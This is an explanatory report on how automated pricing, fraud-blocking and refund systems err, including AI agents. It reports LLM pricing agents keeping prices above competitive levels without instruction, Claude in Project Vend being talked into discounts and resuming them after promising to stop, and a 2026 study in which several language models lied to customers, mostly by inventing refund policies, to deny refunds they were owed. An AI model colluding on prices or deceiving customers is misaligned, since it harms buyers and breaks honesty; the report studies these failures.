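Language models remove the first of these obstacles because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing shops over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both shops' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a machine. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

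How high prices went depended on a few words in the agent's instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each, the first version led to clearly higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. Prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly level, which is bad for the shops too. A manager could write either sentence without thinking of collusion, and a lawyer who read it would probably see nothing wrong.

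Fish and colleagues tested why the agents kept prices high by restarting the simulation from an earlier round, replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and letting it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without the implanted sentence. This is good evidence that the thought of avoiding a price war can raise prices, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the effect, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The agents' behaviour also supports this explanation, though, because they tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds.

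GPT-4 is long out of date, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for agents built on different models, and for shops with unequal demand. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) studied a different kind of market, where sellers choose quantities of several products, and found that language models divided the products up between them. Unlike the agents in the GPT-4 experiments, those that formed cartels in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench games could write to each other, and they proposed prices openly. An investigator who reads those messages has evidence of an agreement.

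The main weakness of all this work is how simple its markets are. Two shops with one product each and perfect knowledge of each other's prices can keep prices high much more easily than 30 sellers with different costs and software, some of whom will cut prices to gain customers. In Calvano's simulations, profits fell when a third and a fourth shop joined, though they stayed above the competitive level. Real shops also run promotions, face new competitors and employ managers who overrule the software.

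Data from real markets suggest that the concern extends beyond simulations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Petrol is also unusually well suited to collusion, because the product is uniform and every rival can read the price from the road. The evidence is strongest for markets with few sellers and visible prices, and it does not show that software keeps prices high in online retail generally.

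### The shop that Claude ran

Pricing agents can also err in the customer's favour, as Claude did with the tungsten cubes in Project Vend. According to Anthropic's account of the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost. It also charged $3 for a cola that was free from a nearby fridge, and kept that price after a customer pointed this out. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind.

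Customers also talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and it gave Anthropic employees 25% off even though they made up about 99% of its customers. After an employee questioned this, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent ran on newer models and had a stock system that showed what each item had cost. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss became rare. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to keep it disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic changed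 the models, tools and procedures together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Requiring research before a quote is the easiest change to copy, and it addresses the most obvious fault, which was quoting a price before knowing the cost.

Anthropic noticed these mistakes because they cost it money. If the agent had overcharged customers by the same amounts, the shop's accounts would have shown a profit.

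### Checks that suit pricing

A *price floor* is the lowest price the software can set, and a *price ceiling* is the highest. A floor at cost would have prevented the loss on the tungsten cubes if the shop had recorded the cost correctly, though such a floor needs exceptions for stock the shop has to clear. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools let a seller set both limits.

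Price ceilings stop absurd prices but do little against collusion, because collusive prices aren't absurd. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found that two sellers' programs had raised the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million on Amazon. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the second set its price at 0.998 times the first's, so each round of repricing raised both by about 27%. Any reasonable ceiling would have stopped them. In a study of collusion, Fish and colleagues told their pricing agents about a ceiling, but it was at least one and a half times the monopoly price.

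Limiting how fast prices can change gives people time to notice a fault before it affects many orders. The shop might let a price move by up to 10% a day and require an employee's approval for anything more. A price rising 10% a day still doubles in about a week, so the shop also needs a limit on the total change over a month. These limits also slow down justified changes, including price cuts when a supplier lowers its prices.

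Floors and speed limits would not have revealed the price differences on Instacart, because $3.99 and $4.79 were both plausible prices for eggs. To find such differences, a platform can record every price it shows, with the discount and any crossed-out original price, and compare what different groups of customers pay for the same item at the same store and time. In a properly random test, the average prices for old and young customers, or for rich and poor districts, should be nearly equal. If one group consistently pays more, personal data, or something correlated with it, has probably affected the price. The researchers made this comparison with 193 volunteers, and a platform could make it with millions of customers.

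The same records would show how often each household was assigned to a higher-priced group. The platform could then reassign households regularly or cap the extra amount any household pays because of the tests. It could also keep a small, random *control group* at the old price to measure how much a test costs the other customers.

When everyone pays the same inflated price, comparing customers won't reveal it, so the shop has to compare its prices with its costs. If its margin widens after it starts using the software, without any change in costs or demand, the shop should find out why, especially if its main rival has adopted similar software. Before using a language model to set prices, the shop can also test it in a simulated market against a copy of the same model and vary the wording of the instructions, as Fish and colleagues did. They quote a 2026 warning to companies that "'The model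 did it' is not compliance," from Daniel Glad, an antitrust official at the US Justice Department.

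## Fraud checks: honest customers whose blocking is never recorded as a mistake

When a fraud check approves a payment, the firm usually finds out within a few months whether the payment was legitimate. Nobody can later dispute a payment that the check blocked, so the firm may never learn whether it turned away a thief or an honest customer.

### From signals to a decision

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud checks, describes the usual course of card fraud. Criminals steal card numbers in bulk, for example by infecting shops' payment terminals with malware, and sell them online for $5 to $20 each. A buyer uses one to order a television, then resells it. When the real cardholder notices the charge and disputes it, the shop loses both the television and the payment.

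The fraud check is meant to predict that chargeback while the customer is still at the checkout. Stripe's model combined thousands of signals into its score, such as whether the internet connection ran through a service that hides its origin and how many payments on the card had been declined in the past day. A firm can approve or block the payment, ask for more proof of identity, or send the case to an employee. A firm that holds customers' money, such as a payment app, can also freeze the whole account.

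Even when a payment is approved, it takes time to learn whether it was fraudulent. Manapat left the most recent 60 days out of the training data to give cardholders time to notice fraud, and *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper on payment risk models, notes that chargebacks can arrive months after the payment. People also disagree about what counts as fraud. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Nathan points out that a shop may regard a payment as fraudulent even if it never turns out to be fraud.

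### What the loss report leaves out

Suppose a firm handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.2% are fraudulent. Its check catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest payments.

| | Number | What the firm learns later |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, let through | 400 | Chargebacks arrive over the following months |
| Fraudulent, blocked | 1,600 | Nothing |
| Honest, let through | 993,010 | No chargeback arrives |
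| Honest, blocked | 4,990 | Nothing, unless the customer complains |

The check blocks 6,590 payments, and about three in four of them (4,990) come from honest customers. The loss report lists the 400 frauds that the check missed, but it omits the blocked honest customers because the firm's records don't distinguish them from the 1,600 blocked thieves.

Now suppose a manager lowers the threshold, so that the check catches 85% of the fraud but blocks 1% of honest payments. Missed frauds fall from 400 to 300, and the report shows a 25% improvement, but the number of honest customers blocked doubles to 9,980.

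Complaints fill little of this gap. Zamir, writing for Sardine, a company that sells fraud tools, says in *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them* that a complaint usually ends up in a support ticket or an inbox. The payment itself rarely gets a label that a fraud team could count.

Better analysis of the same records can't reveal these mistakes either. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this with two hypothetical worlds that match in everything the firm has observed so far, including every score and every outcome that has arrived. The payments the system is now blocking are all fraudulent in one world and all honest in the other. The firm can't tell which world it is in unless it collects new evidence or assumes that the present resembles the past.

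### Retraining on a distorted sample

Fraud changes, so firms retrain their models regularly. If the firm in the example retrains only on approved payments, its data will contain 400 frauds among 993,410 payments, a rate of 0.04% instead of 0.2%. Those frauds are also unusual, because they are the ones the old model missed. If the old model blocked nearly everything that came through an anonymising service, the few such payments left in the data will mostly be ones that looked safe for other reasons, and the new model may score the service as harmless. Nathan warned that models trained this way would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked.

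Manapat describes a firm that trains a model on payments from 2013, starts blocking suspicious ones, and repeats the procedure a year later with much worse results. Manapat agrees that fraudsters adapt, but attributes the size of the decline to the first model, which had changed the data the second one learned from.

The firm could instead count every blocked payment as fraud. Its records would then show 6,990 frauds per million rather than 2,000, but 4,990 of those would be honest customers' payments. A new model trained on these records would learn to block similar payments, and it would appear accurate when it agreed with the old model.

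AI agents can also mistake past fraud decisions for proof of fraud. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on the data of a simulated company, includes a task in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among couriers. Astra labelled a courier a thief if the company's fraud engine had deactivated him or staff had confirmed a theft. The resulting model scored 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, but the score measured agreement with past decisions. The evidence that separated thieves from unlucky couriers was elsewhere in the company's data. Astra's instructions had recommended these labels, so the result mainly shows how much the wording of a task matters. Astra also described the labels in its report as proxies rather than independent proof.

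Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In lending terms, their example has two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. The current model accepts only the smaller group, which makes up 10% of applicants, so every repayment in the data comes from that group. Retraining makes the model rely on group membership as heavily as it can, and it keeps rejecting the other 90%. The case is extreme and the model very simple, so the proof shows that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

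### Letting a random few through

In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (2015), Manapat proposed adding a little randomness to the system's decisions. In the version from the 2018 talk, the system gives each payment it would otherwise block a random 5% chance of going through. The firm then waits to see whether a chargeback arrives. Each released payment stands for 20 that the check would have blocked, so it gets a weight of 20.

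Applied to the example, the system releases about 330 of the 6,590 payments:

| | Released | After weighting by 20 | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Honest | 250 | 5,000 | 4,990 |

The firm now estimates that 76% of the customers it blocks are honest. Luck will shift the count somewhat. For a share *p* estimated from *n* payments, the 95% margin of error is about

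1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which for *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 330 comes to 4.6 percentage points. To halve the margin, the firm has to release four times as many payments. A small shop that blocks 66 payments a month would release about three, and would need years to learn anything useful, so the method suits a payment company that can pool the data of many shops.

The same weights correct the training data. Counting each of the 400 missed frauds once and each of the 80 released frauds 20 times restores the total of 2,000. The firm can also use the released payments to test other thresholds and models without deploying them. If it had released none, it couldn't predict the effect of raising its blocking score from 50 to 62, because it would have no outcomes for payments with scores in between.

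### What it costs, and for whom

One objection is that the firm knowingly lets thieves through. For the shop that loses $100 on each fraud and earns $10 on each honest sale, the 80 frauds cost $8,000 and the 250 honest sales earn $2,500, a net loss of $5,500 per million payments. If a wrongful block does $40 of harm to an honest customer, the 250 released customers avoid $10,000 of harm. If each fraud causes the cardholder $50 of trouble, the 80 cardholders lose $4,000. Counting everyone except the thieves, the experiment has a net benefit of $500.

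That total depends on invented figures and doesn't show who pays. A shop bears nearly all the financial cost of learning about a harm that falls mostly on others. If a payment company runs the experiment, the shop could be paying for a release it didn't choose. The 80 cardholders never agreed to take part either, though neither did the 4,990 people the check turns away.

Thieves could also exploit the releases by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, someone who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts by one person also make the statistics less reliable, because the calculations assume that cases are independent. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw per checkout session and apply the result to every attempt in it.

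A firm can lose less money to fraud by releasing fewer of the riskiest payments. Suppose 5,000 of the 6,590 blocked payments have borderline scores and include 600 frauds, while the other 1,590 have very high scores and include 1,000 frauds. The firm releases one in 20 of the borderline payments and one in 50 of the high-scoring ones, which lets through about 50 frauds instead of 80. It then counts each released borderline payment as 20 payments and each high-scoring one as 50, and the margin of error stays at about five points. Manapat compares this to a budget, such as $10,000 a month, that a risk team is willing to lose and wants to spend where the model is least certain.

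But if the firm releases too few of the highest-scoring payments, its estimate of accuracy becomes unstable. If it releases only one in 10,000, each released payment counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first tracked its accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the period.

### Safer ways to get an answer

Adyen's *Control traffic* describes how the payment company settles a very small, random share of payments as a control group, whatever their risk result. To limit losses, it excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments that have already failed several times in a row, payments from high-risk countries, and anyone on the shop's block or trust lists. Adyen therefore can't use the control group to measure how often its checks wrongly block these payments. For example, if the checks wrongly block most honest customers from a country on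 the high-risk list, Adyen won't learn of it from the control group.

Alternatively, the firm could ask a random share of the customers it would have blocked for extra proof of identity. Suppose it asks 330, of whom 250 are honest, and 200 of the honest customers pass while 50 give up. If 5 of the 80 thieves also pass, the firm sees 205 passes and 125 failures. It learns that roughly 62% or more of the people it was blocking were honest, provided few thieves can pass. It can't tell how many of the 125 were honest customers who gave up, so its estimate of the false positives is low. But it loses far fewer goods to thieves than it would by releasing the payments without a check.

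Another option is to have experienced analysts investigate a random sample of blocked payments while the payments stay blocked. If they check 59 and all are fraudulent, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its blocks affect honest customers. Deng's method also allows for the age of the evidence. If the error rate could rise by one percentage point a month and the audits are on average two months old, the firm has to show an error rate below 3% rather than 5%, which takes 99 checks that all confirm fraud. Analysts checking the system in the example would find a wrongly blocked customer within the first few payments.

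Audits take up the time of the same people whose work the software was meant to reduce. Deng simulated audits on three public datasets, two of card payments and one of cryptocurrency transactions. Assuming error rates stayed constant, software could decide between 67% and 84% of cases, while people still had to review between 24% and 46%, including those checked only as audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually added more work than they saved. The method also relies on analysts getting the answer right, and Zamir says even experts can't reach a conclusion on some blocked payments.

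Firms can find some mistaken blocks without an experiment by looking at what blocked customers do next. If someone pays with another card from the same account an hour later and no chargeback follows, the block was probably a mistake. Zamir considers this the most underrated method. The method misses everyone who left for another shop, so it can't count all false positives. A firm can also ask known customers whether a blocked payment was theirs, as long as answering "yes" doesn't lift the block automatically, since thieves can answer too.

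Valdrighi and colleagues avoid releases by assuming the worst, within stated limits, about every case they can't observe. In their lending experiments, the results were close to those from retraining with every outcome known. The weakness is that setting the limits requires some knowledge of the people the firm rejects, and without any, the worst case is very bad.

### What payment firms report

Manapat described control groups in early talks, and companies still use them. Adyen calls them industry standard and labels each released payment so that the shop can find it. Stripe alters the scores of a small subset of payments, and also uses that subset to estimate how much fraud it catches. Zamir puts the typical control group at 1% of all traffic, but few of those payments help measure how often honest customers are blocked, because most would have gone through anyway. In the example, only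 66 would be payments the check would otherwise have blocked, and the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

Published results are scarcer than published methods. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the company's check wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. The 0.1% is Stripe's own figure for its own product, and it is a fifth of the rate in the example. Even so, per million payments, the check blocks about 1,000 honest customers and stops at most 1,000 frauds. About half of the blocked customers are therefore honest even if the check catches every fraud, and 56% are if it catches 80%.

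Companies prefer to advertise the fraud they stop. Stripe's *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout* says that the system blocked $110 billion in fraud in 2025. Nobody can observe that number directly, because blocked payments never go through and so have no outcome to check. It is also nearly 6% of the $1.9 trillion a year in payments on which Stripe trains the system, whereas fraud makes up about 0.1% of payments by number. Some of the difference could come from thieves who retry the same purchase many times or attempt unusually large ones, and some could come from honest customers who were blocked. Two other figures on the page are more informative together. Dispute rates fell by 17% on average over three years, and since 2024 the share of payments that go through has risen by 3.5% for shops that use the system. Blocking more people could lower dispute rates, but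 it would also reduce the share of payments that go through.

Independent researchers rarely get payment data, so the most detailed recent numbers come from eBay staff. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tested fraud models on real payments from a large e-commerce system between April and July 2026. When the production model was set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 47% of the money it flagged was fraudulent. When it was set to catch 90%, it flagged much more money, and only 30% of that was fraudulent. At these settings, $53 to $70 of every $100 blocked would therefore come from honest buyers.

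The results also varied widely from month to month. At the 80% setting, 61% of the flagged money was fraudulent in April and 19% in May, so a firm that measured its false positives once a year could get very different results depending on the month it chose.

The test behind all of these percentages needed known outcomes, so it could use only payments that earlier checks had let through. Qu and colleagues set out to fix the same gap in training data. They trained on about 3.9 million blocked payments as well as 2.1 million approved ones, using the newest model's risk scores in place of the missing outcomes. This raised the fraudulent share of flagged money from 50% to 55% at the 80% setting and from 33% to 36% at the 90% setting, compared with a model of the same design trained only on approved payments. They warn that the scores are not true labels and that the method can pass on the old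 system's bias if the newest models lack information that drove the original block.

*SR-Fraud* (2026), which tests an AI agent as a fraud detector, has the same limitation. Its 16,140 test payments, 813 of them fraudulent, had all passed an earlier check, so an agent could do very well on the test and still repeat every mistaken block that check made.

### Which honest customers get blocked

An average can hide a large difference between groups. In the example, 0.5% of honest payments are wrongly blocked. Suppose 900,000 honest payments come from established customers, with a rate of 0.3%, and 98,000 come from people with new accounts. The rate for new accounts must then be about 2.3%, nearly eight times as high. The control group of 330 would reveal this gap, because it would contain about 135 honest established customers and 115 honest new ones. It would be too small to reveal a problem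 that affects 50 people in a million, since only two or three of them would be released.

The eBay research contains a hint of such differences. In the instructions for the language model that designed part of the training, Qu and colleagues describe buyers who return after a long absence as "historically over-blocked" and note a high block rate for new accounts. They do not publish error rates for these groups. The high block rate for new accounts may be justified, because thieves often open them. But an honest newcomer has no purchase history to show that she is honest, and she won't build one if the system blocks her first order.

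The same model designed a training target that rewarded blocking at a threshold score of 0.70 for low-risk groups of buyers and 0.45 for the riskiest group. Someone in the riskiest group could therefore lose a purchase at a score that would not block an established buyer's purchase. If the scores already reflect each group's fraud rate, lower thresholds count that rate twice. Qu and colleagues recommend human review, a way to seek redress, and continuous monitoring for differences between groups of buyers.

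These categories describe how people shop, not their age, ethnicity or income. A firm that doesn't record those characteristics can't easily check whether it blocks some groups more often than others. Regulators' fraud statistics don't cover blocked customers, and the EU's AI Act leaves fraud detection off its list of high-risk uses.

### Frozen accounts

Blocking a payment stops one purchase, but freezing an account can stop a person from paying rent, or a business from buying stock, with money that is already theirs. Freezing also removes much of the evidence that could correct the mistake. A shopper whose payment is blocked can show that she is a legitimate customer by using another card, but the owner of a frozen account can't make any more normal payments from it. The fraud model still classifies her as a suspect, and her activity ends on the day of the freeze, just as a thief's would.

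Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, says that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports that he was still trying to recover the money 18 months later, in October 2026, and that he says the closure almost ruined his business. He is suing the bank for the money and better protection for other customers, but no court has yet upheld his allegations. A long freeze can be costly whether software or an employee ordered it. At 5% interest, $50,000 earns $3,750 in 18 months, but a dealer who can't buy stock for that long loses far more.

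Ombudsmen see some of these cases. The article *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge* reports that the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in one year, 44% more than the year before, and that 36% of its rulings favoured the customer. That 36% isn't an error rate for fraud checks, because banks close accounts for many reasons, people who complain to an ombudsman differ from those who give up, and the ombudsman may uphold a complaint because the bank handled a justified closure badly. Still, if more than a third of rulings go against firms, they are missing a lot in their own reviews.

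Releasing frozen accounts at random is harder to justify than releasing blocked payments at random, because a thief could empty an account within minutes. The firm could instead limit the freeze by holding only the disputed sum, allowing small payments to known recipients, or setting a date by which an employee must justify the freeze or lift it. It could also have analysts investigate a random sample of frozen accounts. Investigating an account takes longer than checking a payment, but there are fewer accounts to check and each mistake does more damage.

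AI agents can already make decisions like these in simulations. In *Argo-Bench*, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus froze the payouts of 26 online storefronts, all fraudulent, and closed 130 customer accounts, including 70 of the 80 it was supposed to find. The simulated data contained a shortcut to the fraudulent storefronts, so *Argo-Bench* doesn't present the successes as evidence about real fraud. The simulation has an answer key, but a real company that closed 130 accounts would have to investigate to find out how many of the owners were innocent.

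### Alerts that nobody acts on

Firms can also make the opposite mistake of not following up when a system detects something suspicious. In June 2026, *Australian regulator calls $24.6 million HSBC Australia fine a world first* (Prickett, 2026) reported on a penalty for failing to protect customers from fraud.

The US securities regulator's case against the brokerage Merrill Lynch that month shows how alerts can go uninvestigated. The system looked for money laundering and other suspicious activity rather than stolen cards, but it also used a score and a threshold. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2026), software at Merrill's parent, Bank of America, combined related alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Staff investigated groups with 20 points or more. The rest waited in case further alerts raised their score, and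 alerts still waiting after 13 months expired without an investigation.

The bank regularly took samples from below the threshold and estimated how many would have led to a report to the authorities. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some kinds of low-scoring group deserved reports, sometimes more often than groups above the threshold, but the bank did not change the threshold until December 2023. The uninvestigated activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. When the bank later reviewed the old alerts, Merrill filed numerous reports. Merrill paid $7.5 million to settle the case without admitting the findings.

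The sampling worked, but nobody changed the threshold for more than three and a half years. The same could happen with a control group for blocked payments. Even if it shows that 76% of blocked customers are honest, someone still has to raise the threshold and accept higher reported fraud losses.

Fear of lawsuits may push firms towards blocking. *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk*, a 2026 paper by the lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau, argues that recorded alerts may become evidence of what a bank knew before it released a suspicious payment from an elderly customer. If the bank ignored a correct alert, the customer can sue and use the alert against it. An honest customer whose payment the bank blocks has no comparable record to use in court unless the bank has measured how often it blocks payments wrongly.

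## Refunds: automatic approval, automatic refusal and false promises

A company may never learn whether it decided a refund claim correctly, just as a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was honest. The company can read the customer's explanation and check her order, but it usually closes the case without seeing the goods. It records a payment or a refusal in the same way whether the decision was right or wrong.

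### Seven steps from claim to reply

Take the customer who paid €80 for headphones and received the wrong model. An automated refund goes through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the system does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Matches her login or email address to an account | Accepts a stranger who has taken over her account |
| Find the order | Looks up the headphones, the price and the delivery date | Picks a pair she bought last year |
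| Read the policy | Retrieves the rule for wrong items | Uses the rule for customers who change their mind |
| Check eligibility | Compares the dates and the item with the rule | Counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery |
| Weigh the evidence | Compares her photograph with the product she ordered | Rejects a dark photograph, or accepts a fabricated one |
| Pay or refuse | Sends €80 to her card, or closes the claim | Pays twice, or records a payment that failed |
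| Reply | Tells her what will happen and when | Promises cash when the system has approved only a voucher |

DeepL, a translation company that also sells an AI agent, outlines much the same order for its own product.

If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all seven are right in only about 93% of cases. Some errors have no effect at first. An agent that counts the 30 days from the wrong date will still pay a customer who complains on the second day. This is a *silent fault*, a wrong step that leaves the final result looking correct. It stays unnoticed until somebody complains on the 29th day, when the wrong date can change the decision.

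Errors that have an effect cause the company to pay money it doesn't owe, withhold money it does owe, or promise something its policy doesn't allow. Customers who receive too much have little reason to report it, and those who receive too little may not know what the rules entitle them to.

### Refunds without returns

A *returnless refund*, which Chinese platforms call *refund-only*, is a full or partial refund that a shop pays without asking for the goods back. Hadero (2024), in *Inside ‘returnless refunds,’ where you can get your money back*, reported that some of the biggest US retailers do this without publicising it. It makes sense for cheap goods. If a phone case costs €6 to send back and inspect but resells for €4, the shop loses €2 by taking it back, and the customer has to pack a parcel.

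In their working paper *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan, Zhang and Wu describe a randomised field experiment with nearly one million customers of a large e-commerce platform. For one group, an AI agent assessed the evidence for each refund claim and offered a partial refund that let the customer keep the item. The other group still had to return the goods for a full refund.

The platform paid out more in refunds under the AI policy but spent less on processing returns, and customers bought more from it afterwards. Overall, the policy increased profit. Customers also showed signs of strategic behaviour; presumably, some claimed refunds because it had become easy.

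The increase in later purchases fits other research. The University of Notre Dame's *'Returnless returns' boost brands among consumers* summarises nine laboratory, field and online studies in which Costello and Bechler found that people offered a returnless return are more likely to support the brand.

A company can pay out more and still gain. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 customers are unhappy with a €20 item. If they have to send it back, 300 do. If they can keep it and get €8, 900 accept.

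| | Return the item, get €20 | Keep the item, get €8 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who claim | 300 | 900 |
| Refunds paid | €6,000 | €7,200 |
| Postage and handling | €1,800 | €0 |
| Income from reselling returned goods | €3,000 | €0 |
| Extra profit from later purchases | €0 | €3,000 |
| Net cost to the company | €4,800 | €4,200 |

The company is €600 better off and 600 more customers have received something, but this doesn't show how many of the 900 decisions were right. Suppose 650 of the customers had an item with a small defect worth about €8. Another 150 had nothing wrong with their item and were owed nothing. The remaining 100 had an item so faulty that the company owed them the full €20, but they accepted €8 because it was quick. Correct decisions would also have cost €7,200 (650 × €8 + 100 × €20), so the company pays out the correct total even though more than a quarter of its decisions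 are wrong.

A randomised experiment can't reveal this either, because it compares the average results of policies. To judge individual decisions, somebody has to inspect the goods, which customers keep under this policy. The condition of the item is then a missing outcome, like the honesty of a blocked customer. The company could recover some of these outcomes by paying the refund first and then collecting a random sample of the items at its own expense. If it collected 90 of the 900, it could estimate the error rate of 28% to within about nine percentage points. This wouldn't work for fresh food, and inspectors can't always tell whether an item broke before or after delivery.

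Strategic behaviour can also reduce profit. In the example, another 75 customers each claiming €8 without a reason would cancel the €600 gain. An experiment may underestimate this effect, because word that refunds are easy to get has more time to spread once every customer can have one.

### When the seller pays for the platform's mistake

A platform that sells its own goods bears the cost of an undeserved refund, but on a marketplace the money may come from an independent seller. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people about such cases, including 17 merchants and 13 platform workers (one person had done both jobs). Most had worked with Taobao, Pinduoduo or Douyin, three of China's largest shopping platforms.

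Some refund systems reportedly approve many claims on simple criteria. An after-sales worker for Taobao said that the platform approves refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (less than $3) more or less automatically. On some platforms, certain keywords in a customer's messages can trigger an automated review of the claim, often in the customer's favour. The customer's record also matters, and one merchant said that a normal account gets its first few refund requests approved directly. A person usually decides only after the customer has rejected the automatic offers, or when the sum is large or the account is suspicious.

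Practice differs between platforms and even between employees. A worker at Dewu, another shopping platform, thought software should generally not handle refund-only claims, because they are the most likely to involve abuse.

Approval on these terms relies on photographs being genuine. Until recently, a convincing picture of fake damage took some skill to make, so a photograph was reasonable evidence for a small claim, but image generators have made such pictures easy to produce. Workers told Zhang and colleagues that they often can't tell a fabricated photograph from a real one, and that chatbots classify fabricated damage as an ordinary quality problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest attaching a unique, tamper-evident marker to each item, so that a photograph has to show the exact item the shop sent.

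The merchants see these errors because they know their products and lose the money. One learned of some refunds only after the platform had paid them. Another said it is very hard to get the money back once the platform has closed a case, even if the returned goods turn out to be wrong.

Most of these errors never reach the platform as complaints. A fruit seller said she earns about one yuan per order, so a 20-yuan refund costs her the profit on 20 orders, but contesting it would take more labour than it is worth. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that proving their case takes far more effort than making a claim takes the customer. Eleven also worked to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties, and some pay customers they distrust because a bad review would cost more. A platform that assumes uncontested refunds are correct will therefore undercount its errors.

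The merchants can be wrong as well. One of them is suspicious when a customer says she has already thrown the item away, but an honest customer would also throw away mouldy fruit. The interviews include no independent check of which claims were false, no customers took part, and 29 people are too few to show how common the fraud is. The interviews are better evidence of how the approval rules work and who pays when those rules fail.

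Chinese platforms had begun to respond to merchants' complaints by 2024. That year Taobao gave highly rated shops more say over refunds. KrASIA reported Taobao's claim that it was stopping more than 400,000 "unreasonable" refund-only cases a day and had paid over 300 million yuan (about $42 million) to merchants who had successfully appealed. The label "unreasonable" is Taobao's own, so the figure doesn't show how many of the stopped cases came from honest customers. By compensating merchants, though, Taobao admitted that many automatic refunds had been wrong.

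Jinan Lin, a business-school researcher, compared sellers on a large platform who received authority over refunds with sellers who didn't, before and after the change. The sellers with authority rejected opportunistic claims more often, and their service improved, but they also spent more on negotiating with customers. The platform had chosen sellers with high ratings, who have a reputation to lose, so the result may not apply to sellers who would gain more by refusing every claim.

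### Refusing what the company owes

A company's AI agent can also refuse a valid claim because refusing benefits the company. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models for this in eight kinds of customer service, including shop refunds, airline refunds and rental deposits.

The main difficulty in such a test is telling a lie from a mistake, because a model that misreads the returns policy will say something false without intending to mislead. The researchers therefore asked each model a neutral question before the conversation, such as whether this customer was entitled to a refund to her original payment method. They counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had answered that question correctly.

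The model then dealt with a simulated customer. Its instructions gave it a business reason to prefer the cheaper outcome, such as keeping money in the company, but did not tell it to lie. In 64 of the 112 cases, the company owed the customer what she asked for. In the other 48, a refusal was correct, so the researchers could check that the grading didn't confuse justified refusals with false ones.

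On average, the models lied in about a quarter of the cases in which the customer was in the right, but they differed enormously:

| Model | Lied with a business incentive | Lied when told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36–38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–16% | 86–88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–54% | 86–87% |

The ranges cover customers who started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. Each figure comes from at most 64 conversations, so Opus's 2% represents a single lie. The average is a poor guide to real shops because it gives a small model from 2024 the same weight as a leading one. A good result for one model also does not guarantee the same for its successor. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused refunds in Vending-Bench 2, where its only target was profit.

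Outside debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies involved inventing a policy or misstating the real one, such as making up an exclusion for opened packages. Customers are used to small print, so an invented exclusion sounds as plausible as many real ones.

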